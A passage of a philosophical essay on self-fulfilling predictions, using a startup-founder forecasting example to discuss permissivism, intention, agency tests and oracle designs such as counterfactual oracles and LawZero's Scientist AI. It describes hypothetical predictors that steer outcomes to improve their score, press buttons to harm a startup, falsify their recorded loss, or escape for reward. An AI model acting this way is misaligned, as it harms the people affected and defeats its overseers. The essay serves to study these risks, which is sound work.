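Antill's main example is an eccentric millionaire who offers you a million dollars if you believe that you will be a millionaire. Assuming you have no other prospects, you will be right whether you believe that you will be a millionaire or that you won't. On Velleman's view, you may believe whichever you like, and most people would prefer the belief that gets them the money.

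Antill thinks this confuses the aim of *acquiring a true belief* with the aim of *believing what is true*. The two normally coincide, because the way to make sure you have a true belief about the weather is to find out what the weather is. They don't coincide in the millionaire case, because you can know that your belief will be true, whatever it turns out to be, without knowing whether you will be a millionaire.

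Velleman's argument works if belief has the first aim, since both answers achieve it. If belief has the second aim, a good enough reason to believe something must also be a reason to reject its opposite. Antill contrasts this with practical reasoning, in which a thirsty person can have good enough reason to drink lemonade and good enough reason to drink iced tea, because the two drinks can be equally good. Contradictory statements, however, can't both be true. The fact that either answer would be correct supports both equally, so it isn't yet a good enough reason to believe either.

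In the founder's case, "the chance is 0.1" and "the chance is 0.9" can't both be true, though either would be true if the predictor announced it. A predictor that has the whole reaction curve can therefore work out which forecasts would be accurate if announced, but not yet what the founder's chance is.

Velleman lets preference break the tie. Antill objects that a tie-breaker has to be relevant to the question. Someone with equally strong moral reasons to volunteer at a hospital and at a soup kitchen can choose the hospital because she would rather learn first aid than cooking, but she can't sensibly choose it because she loves Sophocles. Likewise, a fondness for money has no bearing on whether you will be a millionaire, so it can't be your reason for believing that you will.

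Velleman's partial answer relies on Barbara Winters's distinction between what starts a belief and what sustains it. Bernard Williams had argued that nobody can knowingly believe at will, because believing something means taking it to be true, and a person who knew they had adopted a belief for other reasons couldn't do that. Winters noticed that this rules out only *sustaining* a belief by will. A wish might start your belief that you will be a millionaire, and the evidence that the belief creates could immediately begin to sustain it. The retrained predictor's forecast has a similar history. It settled at 0.1 because of an arbitrary first forecast, and the founders' results sustain it from then on.

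Although Antill criticizes Velleman, he argues that people who see that what happens depends on what they believe can decide what is to happen, and so come to believe that it will. They can do this for *optimistic* reasons, which show that it would be good if the belief were true. He distinguishes these from *pragmatic* reasons, which show that it would be good to have the belief. In such cases, he thinks, people should believe whatever would be best if true. If the founder's success is good, a predictor that followed this advice would announce 0.9.

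To do so, it would first have to decide what the startup's chance should be. Antill's solution therefore treats selecting a self-consistent forecast as a decision about the world, which is close to what Heitzig fears from a capable predictor. The solution also requires a view about what is best, and a rival company that would lose customers to the startup might think 0.1 is the better answer.

### Whether evidence can permit two answers

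*Permissivism* is the view that the same evidence can permit more than one attitude towards a claim. Its opponents defend *uniqueness*, the view that the evidence permits at most one. In *Epistemic freedom revisited* (2018), Antill notes that Velleman's permissivism is unusually radical. Milder versions allow two reasonable people to disagree, or one person to follow either of two reasonable methods. Velleman's would allow the same person, using the same method in the same situation, to either believe or disbelieve a claim.

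Muralidharan (2021), in *Permissivism and self-fulfilling propositions*, defends uniqueness by denying that epistemic rationality applies to self-fulfilling beliefs. On this view, epistemic rationality is about tracking truths that are independent of the mind, and self-fulfilling cases differ from ordinary ones in how they feel to the believer, which norms guide belief, and how beliefs relate to the evidence. "Independent of the mind" must presumably mean independent of the belief in question, since people can have rational beliefs about their own headaches.

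If Muralidharan is right, the predictor can still have many rational beliefs about the founder. The reaction curve doesn't depend on which forecast the predictor announces, so the predictor can rationally believe that announcing 0.1 would lead to a chance of 0.1, and announcing 0.9 to a chance of 0.9. But on this view, epistemic rationality doesn't determine which of the two it should announce.

Marxen argues in *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs* that some self-fulfilling beliefs are irrational. In one example, you have strong evidence that you will use your toothbrush again, because you wouldn't usually replace it for another month. If you firmly believed that you would never use it again, you would throw it away, and your belief would be true. Marxen finds it clear that this belief isn't rational, although Velleman, Joyce and several others are committed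 to saying that it is. Marxen argues that if it is rational to believe something, it is rational to act as if it is probably true. But it makes no sense to hurry out tonight to buy a new toothbrush on the grounds that you will probably never use the old one again.

Suppose the founder knows that the predictor nearly always announces 0.1 in cases like hers. A forecast of 0.9 would be correct if the predictor announced it, but she would be foolish to rent a bigger office now as if her chance were 0.9. It would also be foolish if she had no idea which of the three answers was coming, since none of them would then be more likely than not.

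Marxen's argument is convincing about what it is rational to believe *before* the announcement. Velleman could accept that and still say that 0.9 becomes rational as soon as the predictor settles on it. The founder could then rent the office, because investors would soon read the forecast. The remaining dispute is whether a justification that arrives with a belief can justify forming it, as Velleman holds and Long and Fernandes deny.

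### Greaves's leap and the bribe

Philosophers who treat accuracy as the basic goal of belief have had a parallel dispute. They represent a person's confidence in a claim as a *credence*, a number from 0 to 1, and measure its inaccuracy with a scoring rule such as the quadratic loss. On their view, the rules of rational belief are good because following them leads to accurate credences.

Hilary Greaves challenged this programme in 2013 with several examples, which Konek and Levinstein discuss. In *Leap*, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will succeed is x, his chance of success is x. Every credence is therefore self-consistent, and his reaction curve is the diagonal. The expected loss of a credence x is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. Since the credence always matches the chance, the differences in expected loss come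 entirely from the influence term, the part of the score that reflects the forecast's effect on the event. Greaves felt torn between saying that Bob may have any credence and saying that he may have only 0 or 1.

*Imps* is more troubling. Emily can see a child on the grass in front of her. Ten other children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out to play with probability 1 − 0.5x, where x is her credence that the first child is there. If she sets x to 1, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. Her best credence for each of them is then 0.5, which gives a total expected loss of 2.5. If she instead convinces herself that there is no child in front of her, all ten are certain to come out. She is then completely wrong about one child and right about ten, for a total loss of 1. A theory on which people should be as accurate as possible therefore seems to imply that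 Emily should deny what she can see in order to be right about the other ten.

Konek and Levinstein reply that a credence, evaluated as a state, is good if it fits the world as it is, while the act of adopting it is good if it brings about something the agent wants, which might be accuracy. They argue that only the evaluation of states matters for epistemic rationality, because only beliefs as states have the mind-to-world direction of fit. Someone is epistemically irrational if, given her evidence, she ought to regard another credence as more accurate than her own. Emily is irrational in this way if she takes the bribe, because she then has a credence of 0 that a child she can see is there.

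For a single event, their standard selects the self-consistent credences, while an agent that wanted only accuracy would often adopt others. The comparison of cases uses the quadratic loss. In the two promotion cases, Alice's insecure boss is more likely to promote her if she seems to lack confidence.

| Case | Chance of the event at credence x | Rational as a state | Best as an act |
|---|---|---|---|
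| Leap | x | Any credence | 0 or 1 |
| Promotion | 1 − x | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Promotion with a sharp cut-off | 1 if x is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | None | 0.5 |
| The founder's startup | g(x) | 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 | 0 or 1 |

Konek and Levinstein accept that Alice can't be rational in the version with a cut-off. They compare her to Betsy, who has to choose between two buttons that can read her preferences, where the button she doesn't prefer always pays more. They think the fault lies with the world, not the standard.

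In the startup case, the predictor's credence is 1 and the true chance is 0.95. If the chance stayed at 0.95, a credence of 0.95 would have a lower expected loss, 0.0475 instead of 0.05. But if the predictor announced 0.95, investors would react, the chance would fall to about 0.93, and the expected loss would rise to about 0.063. The first comparison counts only what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, and the second counts steering too.

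Konek and Levinstein argue that a belief gains no epistemic value from causing the world to match it. If God believes that there is light, and the belief causes there to be light, the belief is valuable only because it is now true. They also imagine someone who wants to give his partner a birthday present that she will like. He could pay attention to what she wants and buy that, or he could buy socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. The pill may produce a better match, but using it doesn't make him good at choosing presents.

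They add that evaluating beliefs as acts is ordinary practical reasoning for someone who happens to care about accuracy. Such a person might also have reason to build the Large Hadron Collider or read her sister's diary, since both could make her beliefs more accurate, but nobody thinks it is epistemically irrational to leave the diary unread.

Konek and Levinstein's distinction between a belief and a practical act requires a state separate from the act, and some predictors have one. On their view, the score-maximising predictor's estimate of 0.95 is a faultless belief, and its announcement of 1 is a practical act aimed at getting a good score. The retrained predictor has only its stored number, which its developers judge purely by how well it fits the results.

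Konek and Levinstein say that epistemic rationality governs which credences people hold, not what they do. In the founder's case, it permits three credences. A predictor that announces 0.1 to every founder is as rational, by this standard, as one that announces 0.9 to all of them. If the second predictor chose 0.9 to help the founders, its reason was practical, and we can't infer that reason from its accuracy.

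## Which outcome is wanted, and which is a by-product

When a predictor announces 0.1 to the founder, it gets a fairly good score and the startup becomes easy to forecast. The founder will probably fail, her landlord will lose a tenant, and a rival company will gain customers. Even if the selection expresses a desire, the predictor needn't want all of these outcomes. It might want only the good score, it might prefer predictable worlds, which is Heitzig's worry, or it might want the founder to fail. There might be no fact about which of these it wants.

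### Intended and foreseen effects

*Terror Bomber* and *Strategic Bomber* are the usual pair of cases for distinguishing what people intend from what they only foresee. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* credits the pair to Michael Bratman, who drew on earlier examples by Anscombe and Jonathan Bennett. Both bombers want to weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school to terrify the population by killing the children. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions factory and knows the blast will kill the children in the school next door.

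Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans, so he can tell the bombers apart without asking how they feel about the deaths. Peet (2022), in *Contrastive Intentions*, lists three marks of intention that Bratman identified. Someone who intends an outcome must work out how to achieve it, must reject conflicting options, and usually tries to bring it about. If the school is empty that day, Terror Bomber has to find the children or think of another plan, while Strategic Bomber can fly as arranged. If a useful troop movement would cause the enemy to evacuate the school, only Terror Bomber has a reason not to order it.

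These tests are hard to apply to the founder's predictor, which has nothing left to plan once it has announced a number. So suppose a button unexpectedly appears after the announcement. Pressing it gives the startup a small grant, which raises its chance of success by three percentage points.

After a forecast of 0.9, the grant would lower the expected quadratic loss from 0.09 to 0.066, so a score-maximising predictor would press the button. After a forecast of 0.1, the grant would raise the loss from 0.09 to 0.114, so the predictor would not press it, but would press a different button that reduced the startup's chances.

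After announcing 0.9, the predictor meets all three of Bratman's conditions for intending the startup to succeed. It looks for ways to help, it would refuse to publish a gloomy report that might scare off customers, and it would try something else if the grant fell through. But before the announcement it was indifferent between success and failure. It is like a gambler who doesn't care which horse wins until she has bet on one, and then bribes jockeys to help it win. She intends that horse to win, but only as a means to the payout.

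The landlord's rent is a by-product on any of Bratman's tests. The predictor's calculation doesn't include it, and if the landlord lost the building for some other reason, the predictor would do nothing about it.

Peet offers a useful way to describe intentions that depend so heavily on the alternatives. Suppose a billionaire offers Ben three million dollars to pump poisonous gas into a house. Ben discovers a family inside but keeps pumping because he would lose the money if he stopped. Most people deny that Ben *intends* to kill the family. Yet it sounds right to say that he intends to kill them *rather than stop pumping*. He doesn't intend to kill them rather than let them live, because he would happily keep pumping and spare them if he could. Peet concludes that an intention relates a person to both an action and an alternative.

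On this view, a score-maximising predictor can intend the founder to succeed rather than have an even chance of success, without intending her to succeed rather than fail with equal certainty. This seems more accurate than a simple yes or no. It also doesn't excuse the predictor, just as it doesn't change the fact that Ben killed the family.

### Changing the circumstances

Di Nucci, in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, argues that the standard story does not settle the bombers' psychology. If they have the same beliefs about what each bombing would cause, it is unclear why Terror Bomber sets out to kill children at all. An announcement of 0.1 alone leaves at least as much unsettled. An investigator can learn more by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the startup's fate changes too.

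The table shows the startup's final chance of success under three predictors. The score-maximising predictor can announce only self-consistent forecasts here, and when two have the same expected loss, it announces the lower one. The retrained predictor starts at 0.4 and is refitted until its forecast settles. The success-seeking predictor, which is hypothetical and also limited to self-consistent forecasts, announces whichever one gives the startup the best chance.

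| Change | Score-maximising | Retrained | Success-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| The question is about failure, not success | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| The upper self-consistent forecast moves from 0.9 to 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| The lower self-consistent forecast moves from 0.1 to 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| The starting forecast is 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| No investor sees the forecast | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
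| The grant button appears after the forecast | 0.10 (not pressed) | 0.10 (not pressed) | 0.93 (pressed) |

We learn most about the score-maximising predictor by moving the self-consistent forecasts. With the usual investors, 0.1 and 0.9 tie, each with an expected loss of 0.09. Suppose investors become a little more enthusiastic about companies with good forecasts, which moves the upper self-consistent forecast to 0.95. Its expected loss falls to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so the predictor selects it, and the founder's chance of success rises from 10% to 95%. If investors instead become gloomier about companies with bad forecasts, the lower self-consistent forecast moves to 0.05. The predictor then selects that one, because its expected loss is now 0.0475, and the founder has only a 5% chance of success.

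The score-maximising predictor wants neither the founder's failure nor her success for its own sake. If it wanted her to fail, it would have stayed at 0.1 in the first case, and if it wanted her to succeed, it would have stayed at 0.9 in the second. Even moving the upper forecast to 0.901 would be enough to switch it from failure to success.

Changing the question from success to failure gives a misleading result for the retrained predictor. It starts with a 0.4 chance of failure, so investors see a 0.6 chance of success. That is still below the tipping point of 0.8, and refitting again lowers the chance of success to 0.1. The founder fails with either wording, just as she would if the predictor wanted her to. Heitzig uses the same relabelling to check whether a rule favours small or large probabilities, and it works well for that. But a predictor can pass this test for wanting failure just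 because most starting points lead to failure.

If the starting forecast is 0.85 instead, the retrained predictor settles at 0.9. A predictor that wanted the founder to fail would try to get back to 0.1 from any starting forecast, so it is a mistake to say that this one does.

When the forecast can't influence the investors, all three predictors forecast 0.4, the only correct answer, so their forecasts don't distinguish them. The test is more useful if the predictor can restore its influence. The success-seeking predictor would do so because that would raise the startup's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.9. The score-maximising predictor would do so too, because its expected loss would fall from 0.24 to 0.09. An investigator who saw the score-maximising predictor restore its influence might therefore wrongly suspect that it wanted the startup to succeed.

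The score-maximising and success-seeking predictors would behave differently if the startup were weaker. Suppose its chance of success is only 0.03 when investors see no forecast, while the self-consistent forecasts with investors are still 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. With the connection cut, the expected loss is about 0.029, which is lower than any the score-maximising predictor could get by influencing investors, so it would leave the connection cut. The success-seeking predictor would still repair it. The retrained predictor would not repair it in either case, because it can respond to a broken connection only by learning the new success rate.

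### A good score or a predictable world

It is harder to tell whether a predictor wants a good score or a predictable world. When it announces only self-consistent forecasts, its expected loss equals the uncertainty of the event, so in each row of the table, both desires lead it to announce the same forecast.

One difference between wanting a predictable world and wanting a good score is how far the desire extends. Suppose the forecast also affects the founder's rival, but nobody scores the predictor on what happens to the rival. If the predictor announces 0.1, the rival has a 50% chance of surviving, and if it announces 0.9, the rival has a 95% chance. A predictor that wanted the world in general to be predictable would announce 0.9, because both companies' futures would then be fairly certain. For a predictor that wanted only a good score, the forecasts would still be tied, and it would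 announce 0.1 because it comes first.

Another difference is whether the predictor cares about the record or about what the record measures. Suppose it could make its developers' files show a loss of zero whatever happened to the startup. A predictor that wanted a good recorded score would do so and then have no further use for investors, whereas one that wanted startups to be predictable would gain nothing by falsifying the files. Wanting a good recorded score is more worrying for the developers, but probably less so for the founder, whose fate would no longer matter to the predictor.

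### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a formal definition of an agent on tests of this kind. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change how it behaves if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can stop the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat wouldn't change either if its heater started to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that. The paper therefore counts the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

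The method also separates ends from means. In one example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares, and the cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. If it slipped three-quarters of the time and knew this, it would aim left to end up on the right. If an experimenter made the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it goes, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

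An investigator could do much the same with the founder's predictor by giving every forecast the same score. The score-maximising predictor would stop adjusting to how investors react, because the startup's success or failure mattered only insofar as it affected the score, but the success-seeking predictor would carry on as before.

The retrained predictor is a harder case, because the definition also requires that the system stop adapting when its output has no effects. If the developers copy the last success rate into the predictor, the stored number would follow the success rate even if nobody read or scored the forecasts, so announcing it isn't a decision on this definition. If they instead adjust the number in small steps to reduce the predictor's loss, the adjustments would stop if every forecast got the same score. The predictor and its training together then count as an agent whose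 goal is a good score, although the founder's prospects are the same under both procedures.

Kenton and colleagues also use adaptation to test whether a system is *trying* to influence something. They consider a recommender that chooses content using a model of its users. If the developers built that model from past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations would change what the system recommends. Kenton and colleagues interpret this adaptation as goal-directed influence on people's opinions.

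That inference seems too quick for a retrained predictor. If the investors' tipping point moved from 0.8 to 0.3, the predictor that starts at 0.4 would settle at 0.9 instead of 0.1. Its forecasts would have changed because its influence had changed, but it would have gained nothing, since the expected loss is the same at 0.9 as at 0.1. *Discovering Agents* excludes such cases from its formal guarantees by assuming that every agent chooses the best policy available to it. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that without assumptions like this one, their procedure can find decisions where there are none. They also note that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the investigator puts in the model.

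### Outcomes that provide the reason for an action

Whether a system is an agent is a different question from which outcomes it intends. In the simplest version of the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024), an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent were that other action also guaranteed to cause the outcome.

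In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, but he would still want to start it if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to collect the insurance but not to destroy the car, even if he knows the fire will destroy it.

Suppose the self-consistent forecasts for the founder's startup include 0.1 and 0.95, and both the success-seeking and the score-maximising predictors announce 0.95. Now suppose the startup were guaranteed the same 95% chance of success after a forecast of 0.1. Announcing 0.1 would then be just as good for the success-seeking predictor, so by this comparison it intends the startup to succeed. The score-maximising predictor doesn't, because announcing 0.1 would be much worse for it, with an expected loss of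 0.77.

This appears to conflict with Bratman's tests, according to which the predictor does intend success once it has announced a high forecast. The conflict comes from which alternative we compare publishing with. Suppose the predictor could also write 0.95 on a slip of paper and lock it in a drawer (setting aside the rule that its forecasts must be self-consistent). The startup would then have a 0.4 chance of success, and the expected loss would be about 0.54. If the startup were guaranteed a 95% chance anyway, locking the forecast away would be just as good as publishing it. So, compared with locking it away, the predictor publishes its forecast *in order to* make the startup succeed.

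Ward and colleagues allow for this by defining intention relative to a set of alternatives, and somebody has to choose that set. Peet's view fits well here because it makes the alternative part of the intention. The predictor publishes 0.95 rather than hiding it because of how publication affects the startup, but it announces 0.95 rather than 0.1 because of how each forecast affects the predictor's score.

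### Tests on trained systems

Ward and colleagues note that it is hard to examine what causes and effects a real AI system represents, so they also give a behavioural test. An investigator guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. They prove that this test agrees with their original definition if the system always chooses the best policy and departs from its default only when it gains by it.

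The test can fail for a predictor with few options. Suppose the success-seeking predictor learns that the startup will have a 90% chance of success whatever the predictor announces. It still announces 0.9, because that is now the only self-consistent forecast. Its behaviour hasn't changed, so by the test it doesn't intend to help the startup, although it was designed only to do that. The grant button would reveal the intention, because the predictor would stop pressing it if the grant were certain to arrive anyway.

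Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end. When di Langosco and colleagues put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on this version, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course to collect them, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin. In the standard version, both agents would have seemed to want the coin equally. Similarly, two predictors can agree about every ordinary founder and differ when a self-consistent forecast moves.

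They also tested GPT-4. When they told it to make a user say "banana", it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user said "banana" without help, but kept hinting when the user said "apple". In another conversation, a user who feared a heart attack asked about taking aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended aspirin. By the behavioural test, its first answer was intended to get the user to seek medical help.

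A third conversation shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations of the refusal. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or the name may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against avoiding harm, in which case it may have intended to teach the user when it first translated the instructions.

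The same problem could affect tests of a language model that makes public forecasts. If an investigator tells the model that no investors will see its answer, it may treat the question as a test or as a request for a franker opinion. A changed forecast then wouldn't show what the model wanted to happen to the startup. Changing which forecasts are self-consistent is probably safer, because the investigator can keep the question the same and vary only the information about investors.

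Kenton and colleagues say that most trained policies aren't agents by themselves, because they can't adapt after training. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 can still adapt within a conversation, so their test can apply to it directly. That seems right for systems that can read about a change and respond to it. This ability makes current language models better candidates for having goals of their own than the policies Kenton and colleagues had in mind.

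The GPT-4 conversations are demonstrations that use a handful of prompts and a model that newer systems have long since surpassed. They also include no forecasts that affect the events they predict. The 2026 field experiment by Luo, Yao and Zhang is closer to the founder's situation, but it didn't vary what the recommender could gain from its users' behaviour, so it can't show whether the recommender was aiming at particular habits.

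### When attributing a desire explains more

Dennett's view, which Frankish applied to ChatGPT, is a form of *interpretationism*, as is Davidson's. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald describe interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The system needn't be conscious or intelligent, and its desires needn't each correspond to a particular part of it.

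Lederman and Mahowald apply this to language models that make up a name for a new thing and go on using it. The name can't have got its reference from the training data, because nobody there used it for that thing. Such behaviour is easier to explain by attributing intentions to the model than by describing its implementation. For an interpretationist, this is direct evidence that the model has intentions.

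Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that if the view required only that such attributions be possible, a thermometer might count as having desires. They report that interpretationists like Dennett therefore require the attribution to explain the system *better* than treating it as a physical object or a designed device does. The retrained predictor doesn't meet this condition because it is too easy to predict from its design.

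It is less clear whether the score-maximising predictor in the table wants anything. We can predict which forecast it will choose after either self-consistent forecast moves by saying that it wants a good score, or equally well by the rule that it announces the self-consistent forecast closest to 0 or 1, and the lower one if there is a tie. As long as the predictor can only announce numbers, attributing a desire to it explains nothing that the rule doesn't.

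Attributing a desire to the predictor becomes useful when it can do more than one thing. If we assume it wants a good score, we can predict that it will press the grant button after a forecast of 0.9 but not after a forecast of 0.1, and that it will repair a connection to investors only when that improves its score. We can't predict this from the simple rule. An interpretationist could therefore deny that the predictor has a desire when it can only announce numbers, but accept that it has one when it can also use the button and repair the connection.

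A dispositional theory is more permissive, since either predictor can count as wanting a good score. Ward and colleagues' criterion also applies to a predictor with only one kind of output. They ask which outcomes make the predictor's action worth choosing, and they don't require the answer to be more useful than a description of the mechanism.

Interpretationism also gives the clearest account of how a desire could lack a determinate object. Suppose a predictor announces only self-consistent forecasts about a single startup, uses the quadratic rule in its internal calculations, and never receives an actual score. It has no record to falsify, and it can't affect the rival. The descriptions "it wants a good score" and "it wants the startup to be predictable" then imply the same forecast in every situation it could face. For an interpretationist, nothing further could make one description true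 and the other false.

Papineau might reply that the predictor's history settles which outcome it wants, if its developers had selected it for good scores and not for predictable startups. But someone who chose the quadratic rule because it rewards certainty could describe what they were selecting for in either way. This indeterminacy seems no more troubling than a similar one about a diner who always orders a single dish, the cheapest. She could want the lowest price or the smallest bill, and the difference starts to matter only when she can order two courses.

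The founder has less reason to worry about this indeterminacy, because both descriptions give the same prediction about her company. If investors become slightly more enthusiastic, the predictor will announce the higher forecast and she will probably succeed, whereas a predictor that wanted her to fail would keep announcing 0.1.

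## Selection by a rule fixed in advance

Several researchers have tried to design predictors that have nothing to select, so that what a predictor wants would no longer matter. Such a design might remove the agency, move it to another part of the system, or only make it harder to detect.

### Forecasting what would happen if nobody read the forecast

The oldest of these designs is the counterfactual oracle, which forecasts what would happen if nobody saw its answer (0.4 in the founder's case). Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed hiding a small random share of the oracle's answers and scoring only those, automatically, once the outcome is known. The oracle shuts down before anyone reads the other answers. It can therefore earn a score only when its answer affects nothing.

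Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. The self-consistent prediction for that company is 10.5, but the training does not lead the network to it.

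Heitzig objects that someone who has read the answer, like the founder who hears 0.4, is not in the world it describes. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, sees the same feature as an advantage, because a counterfactual forecast has "no loops in the definition" and is therefore easy to interpret. Comparing it with a self-consistent forecast also gives an idea of how much an answer could influence events. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the answer is hidden only in the oracle's planning model. It adds that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can then prevent from coming true. Heitzig's objection is therefore strong if the founder wants to know her chances, but weaker if she wants a warning.

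The design removes the oracle's choice among 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, but not its desire for a good score. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume an oracle that maximises reward and would escape if doing so increased its reward. Suppose the system has hidden an answer of 0.4, and the oracle finds a button that lowers the startup's chance by three percentage points. Pressing it would reduce the expected loss from 0.24 to 0.234, so the oracle would press it.

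### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues want a predictor that never acquires such a desire. Their Predictor is the central part of the Scientist AI, a project of the Montreal nonprofit LawZero. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as depending on affordances (what a system can do), goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. The project tries to limit affordances and goal-directedness while pursuing intelligence. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the aim as honest predictions "without pursuing goals of its own".

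The Predictor is trained on a fixed collection of records to match what an ideal reasoner would believe after seeing them. It treats an announced forecast as an *intervention*, a change someone makes from outside, not as evidence. Suppose predictors usually announce 0.9 for founders with good track records. Someone who merely learned that a predictor had announced 0.9 for a founder could infer that she probably has a good track record. The Predictor must instead estimate what would happen if someone set the announcement to 0.9 regardless of her track record.

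The Predictor can do this for every possible announcement, so in effect it draws the founder's reaction curve. Each question about a particular announcement has only one correct answer, so the Predictor has no fixed points to choose among.

The rule against rewarding or selecting a Predictor for the effects of its answers also covers choosing which saved copy to release, so a company couldn't train twenty copies and keep those whose founders proved most predictable. Developers may add the results of past announcements to the records for a later training run, but only as ordinary evidence. Unlike the retrained predictor, a predictor trained on these records would learn only that announcing 0.4 leads to 0.31, which wouldn't push it towards 0.1.

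Bengio and colleagues also formalize this requirement as *consequence-invariance*. Roughly, if two possible futures were equally likely beforehand, swapping them should not change the Predictor's answers. Their example is a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the announced forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in this range is self-consistent, so a predictor could steer the marker without ever being wrong.

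A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat left and right as mirror images. It can't drive the marker to +5 from both sides, because it would have to push it equally hard towards −5. But it can hold the marker near zero by announcing 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left and 1/4 whenever it is to the right. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which matters here because such a predictor would meet the requirement, make only accurate forecasts, and still reliably bring about one outcome.

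Swapping success and failure doesn't protect the founder either, because her investors don't react symmetrically to good and bad forecasts. A forecast of 0.4 leads to a chance of 0.31. If their reactions were symmetrical, a forecast of 0.6 would lead to a chance of 0.69, but it leads to 0.54.

### The scaffold that breaks the tie

When the system has to publish a forecast, a separate program, the *scaffold*, looks for a fixed point, which is a forecast that the Predictor would still make after accounting for the effects of publishing it. For the founder, it finds 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to choose by explicit criteria that people can audit. They allow measures of how well the Predictor fits its data, how nearly a candidate satisfies the self-consistency equation, and the predicted probability of harm. The founder's three forecasts come from the same Predictor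 and all satisfy the equation exactly, so only predicted harm can distinguish between them.

The scaffold announces 0.9 if the designers define harm as the startup's failure, and 0.1 if the startup is developing something dangerous and they define harm as its product reaching the market. Bengio and colleagues say that people have to decide what counts as harm and that this is very difficult.

The scaffold can also withhold a forecast that would raise the odds of harm too much compared with giving no answer. If harm means failure, the odds of harm are 1.5 to 1 with no forecast and 9 to 1 after a forecast of 0.1, so a strict enough limit would block that forecast. This assumes silence is the cautious option, which may be false for a founder who needs an answer to raise money.

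A selection rule can determine which outcome occurs even if it doesn't refer to outcomes. When no forecast is self-consistent, the scaffold may announce the one that comes closest. In the example of the investors who rescue only companies with forecasts below 0.5, a forecast of 0.50 misses the true chance by 0.30 and a forecast of 0.49 misses it by 0.31. The scaffold therefore announces 0.50, and the company probably fails, though it would probably have survived if the forecast had been 0.49.

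Bengio and colleagues accept that a system may be agentic even if its Predictor isn't, and they want any agency to be in code that people can inspect. Their description fits the founder's case. With harm defined as failure, the Predictor and scaffold together behave just like the success-seeking predictor that can announce only self-consistent forecasts. They announce 0.9 when asked about success and 0.1 when asked about failure, and they follow the upper forecast if it moves.

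On the belief-mediated theory, this combination wants the startup to succeed, or at least not to fail. Neither part wants this alone, because the Predictor estimates how investors would react without ranking the results, and the scaffold supplies only the ranking. So the design moves the desire without removing it, but an auditor can read the ranking directly instead of inferring it from the system's behaviour.

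### Answering with a set of probabilities

Heitzig wants to take this choice away from the scaffold too. In this proposal the oracle reports a *credal set*, a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Let f(C) be the true chance of success after the oracle announces the set C. For a set with one member, f is the reaction function, so f({0.4}) = 0.31. For the empty set, which means refusing to answer, f is the baseline of 0.4.

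If the only requirement is that f(C) be a member of C, there is no single smallest set for a rule to select, because {0.1} and {0.9} both meet the requirement and have no members in common. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also meets it, but gives the founder no information.

Heitzig therefore asks for more. An investor who hears a set may settle on part of it and act as if that part were the whole answer. In a *strongly self-consistent* set, every such narrowing leads to a probability in the set, and every probability in the set results from some narrowing:

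C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

The empty set is part of every set, so every strongly self-consistent set contains the baseline.

To work out an example, we need to know how people react to a set. Heitzig supposes that they respond to the midpoint of its range, m, but that a wide range unsettles them and pulls the chance of success back towards 0.4. If w is the width of the range, then

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w)·g(m) + 0.6w·0.4.

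The calculation starts from the empty set and repeatedly collects the results of every part of the current set:

1. The empty set gives 0.4.
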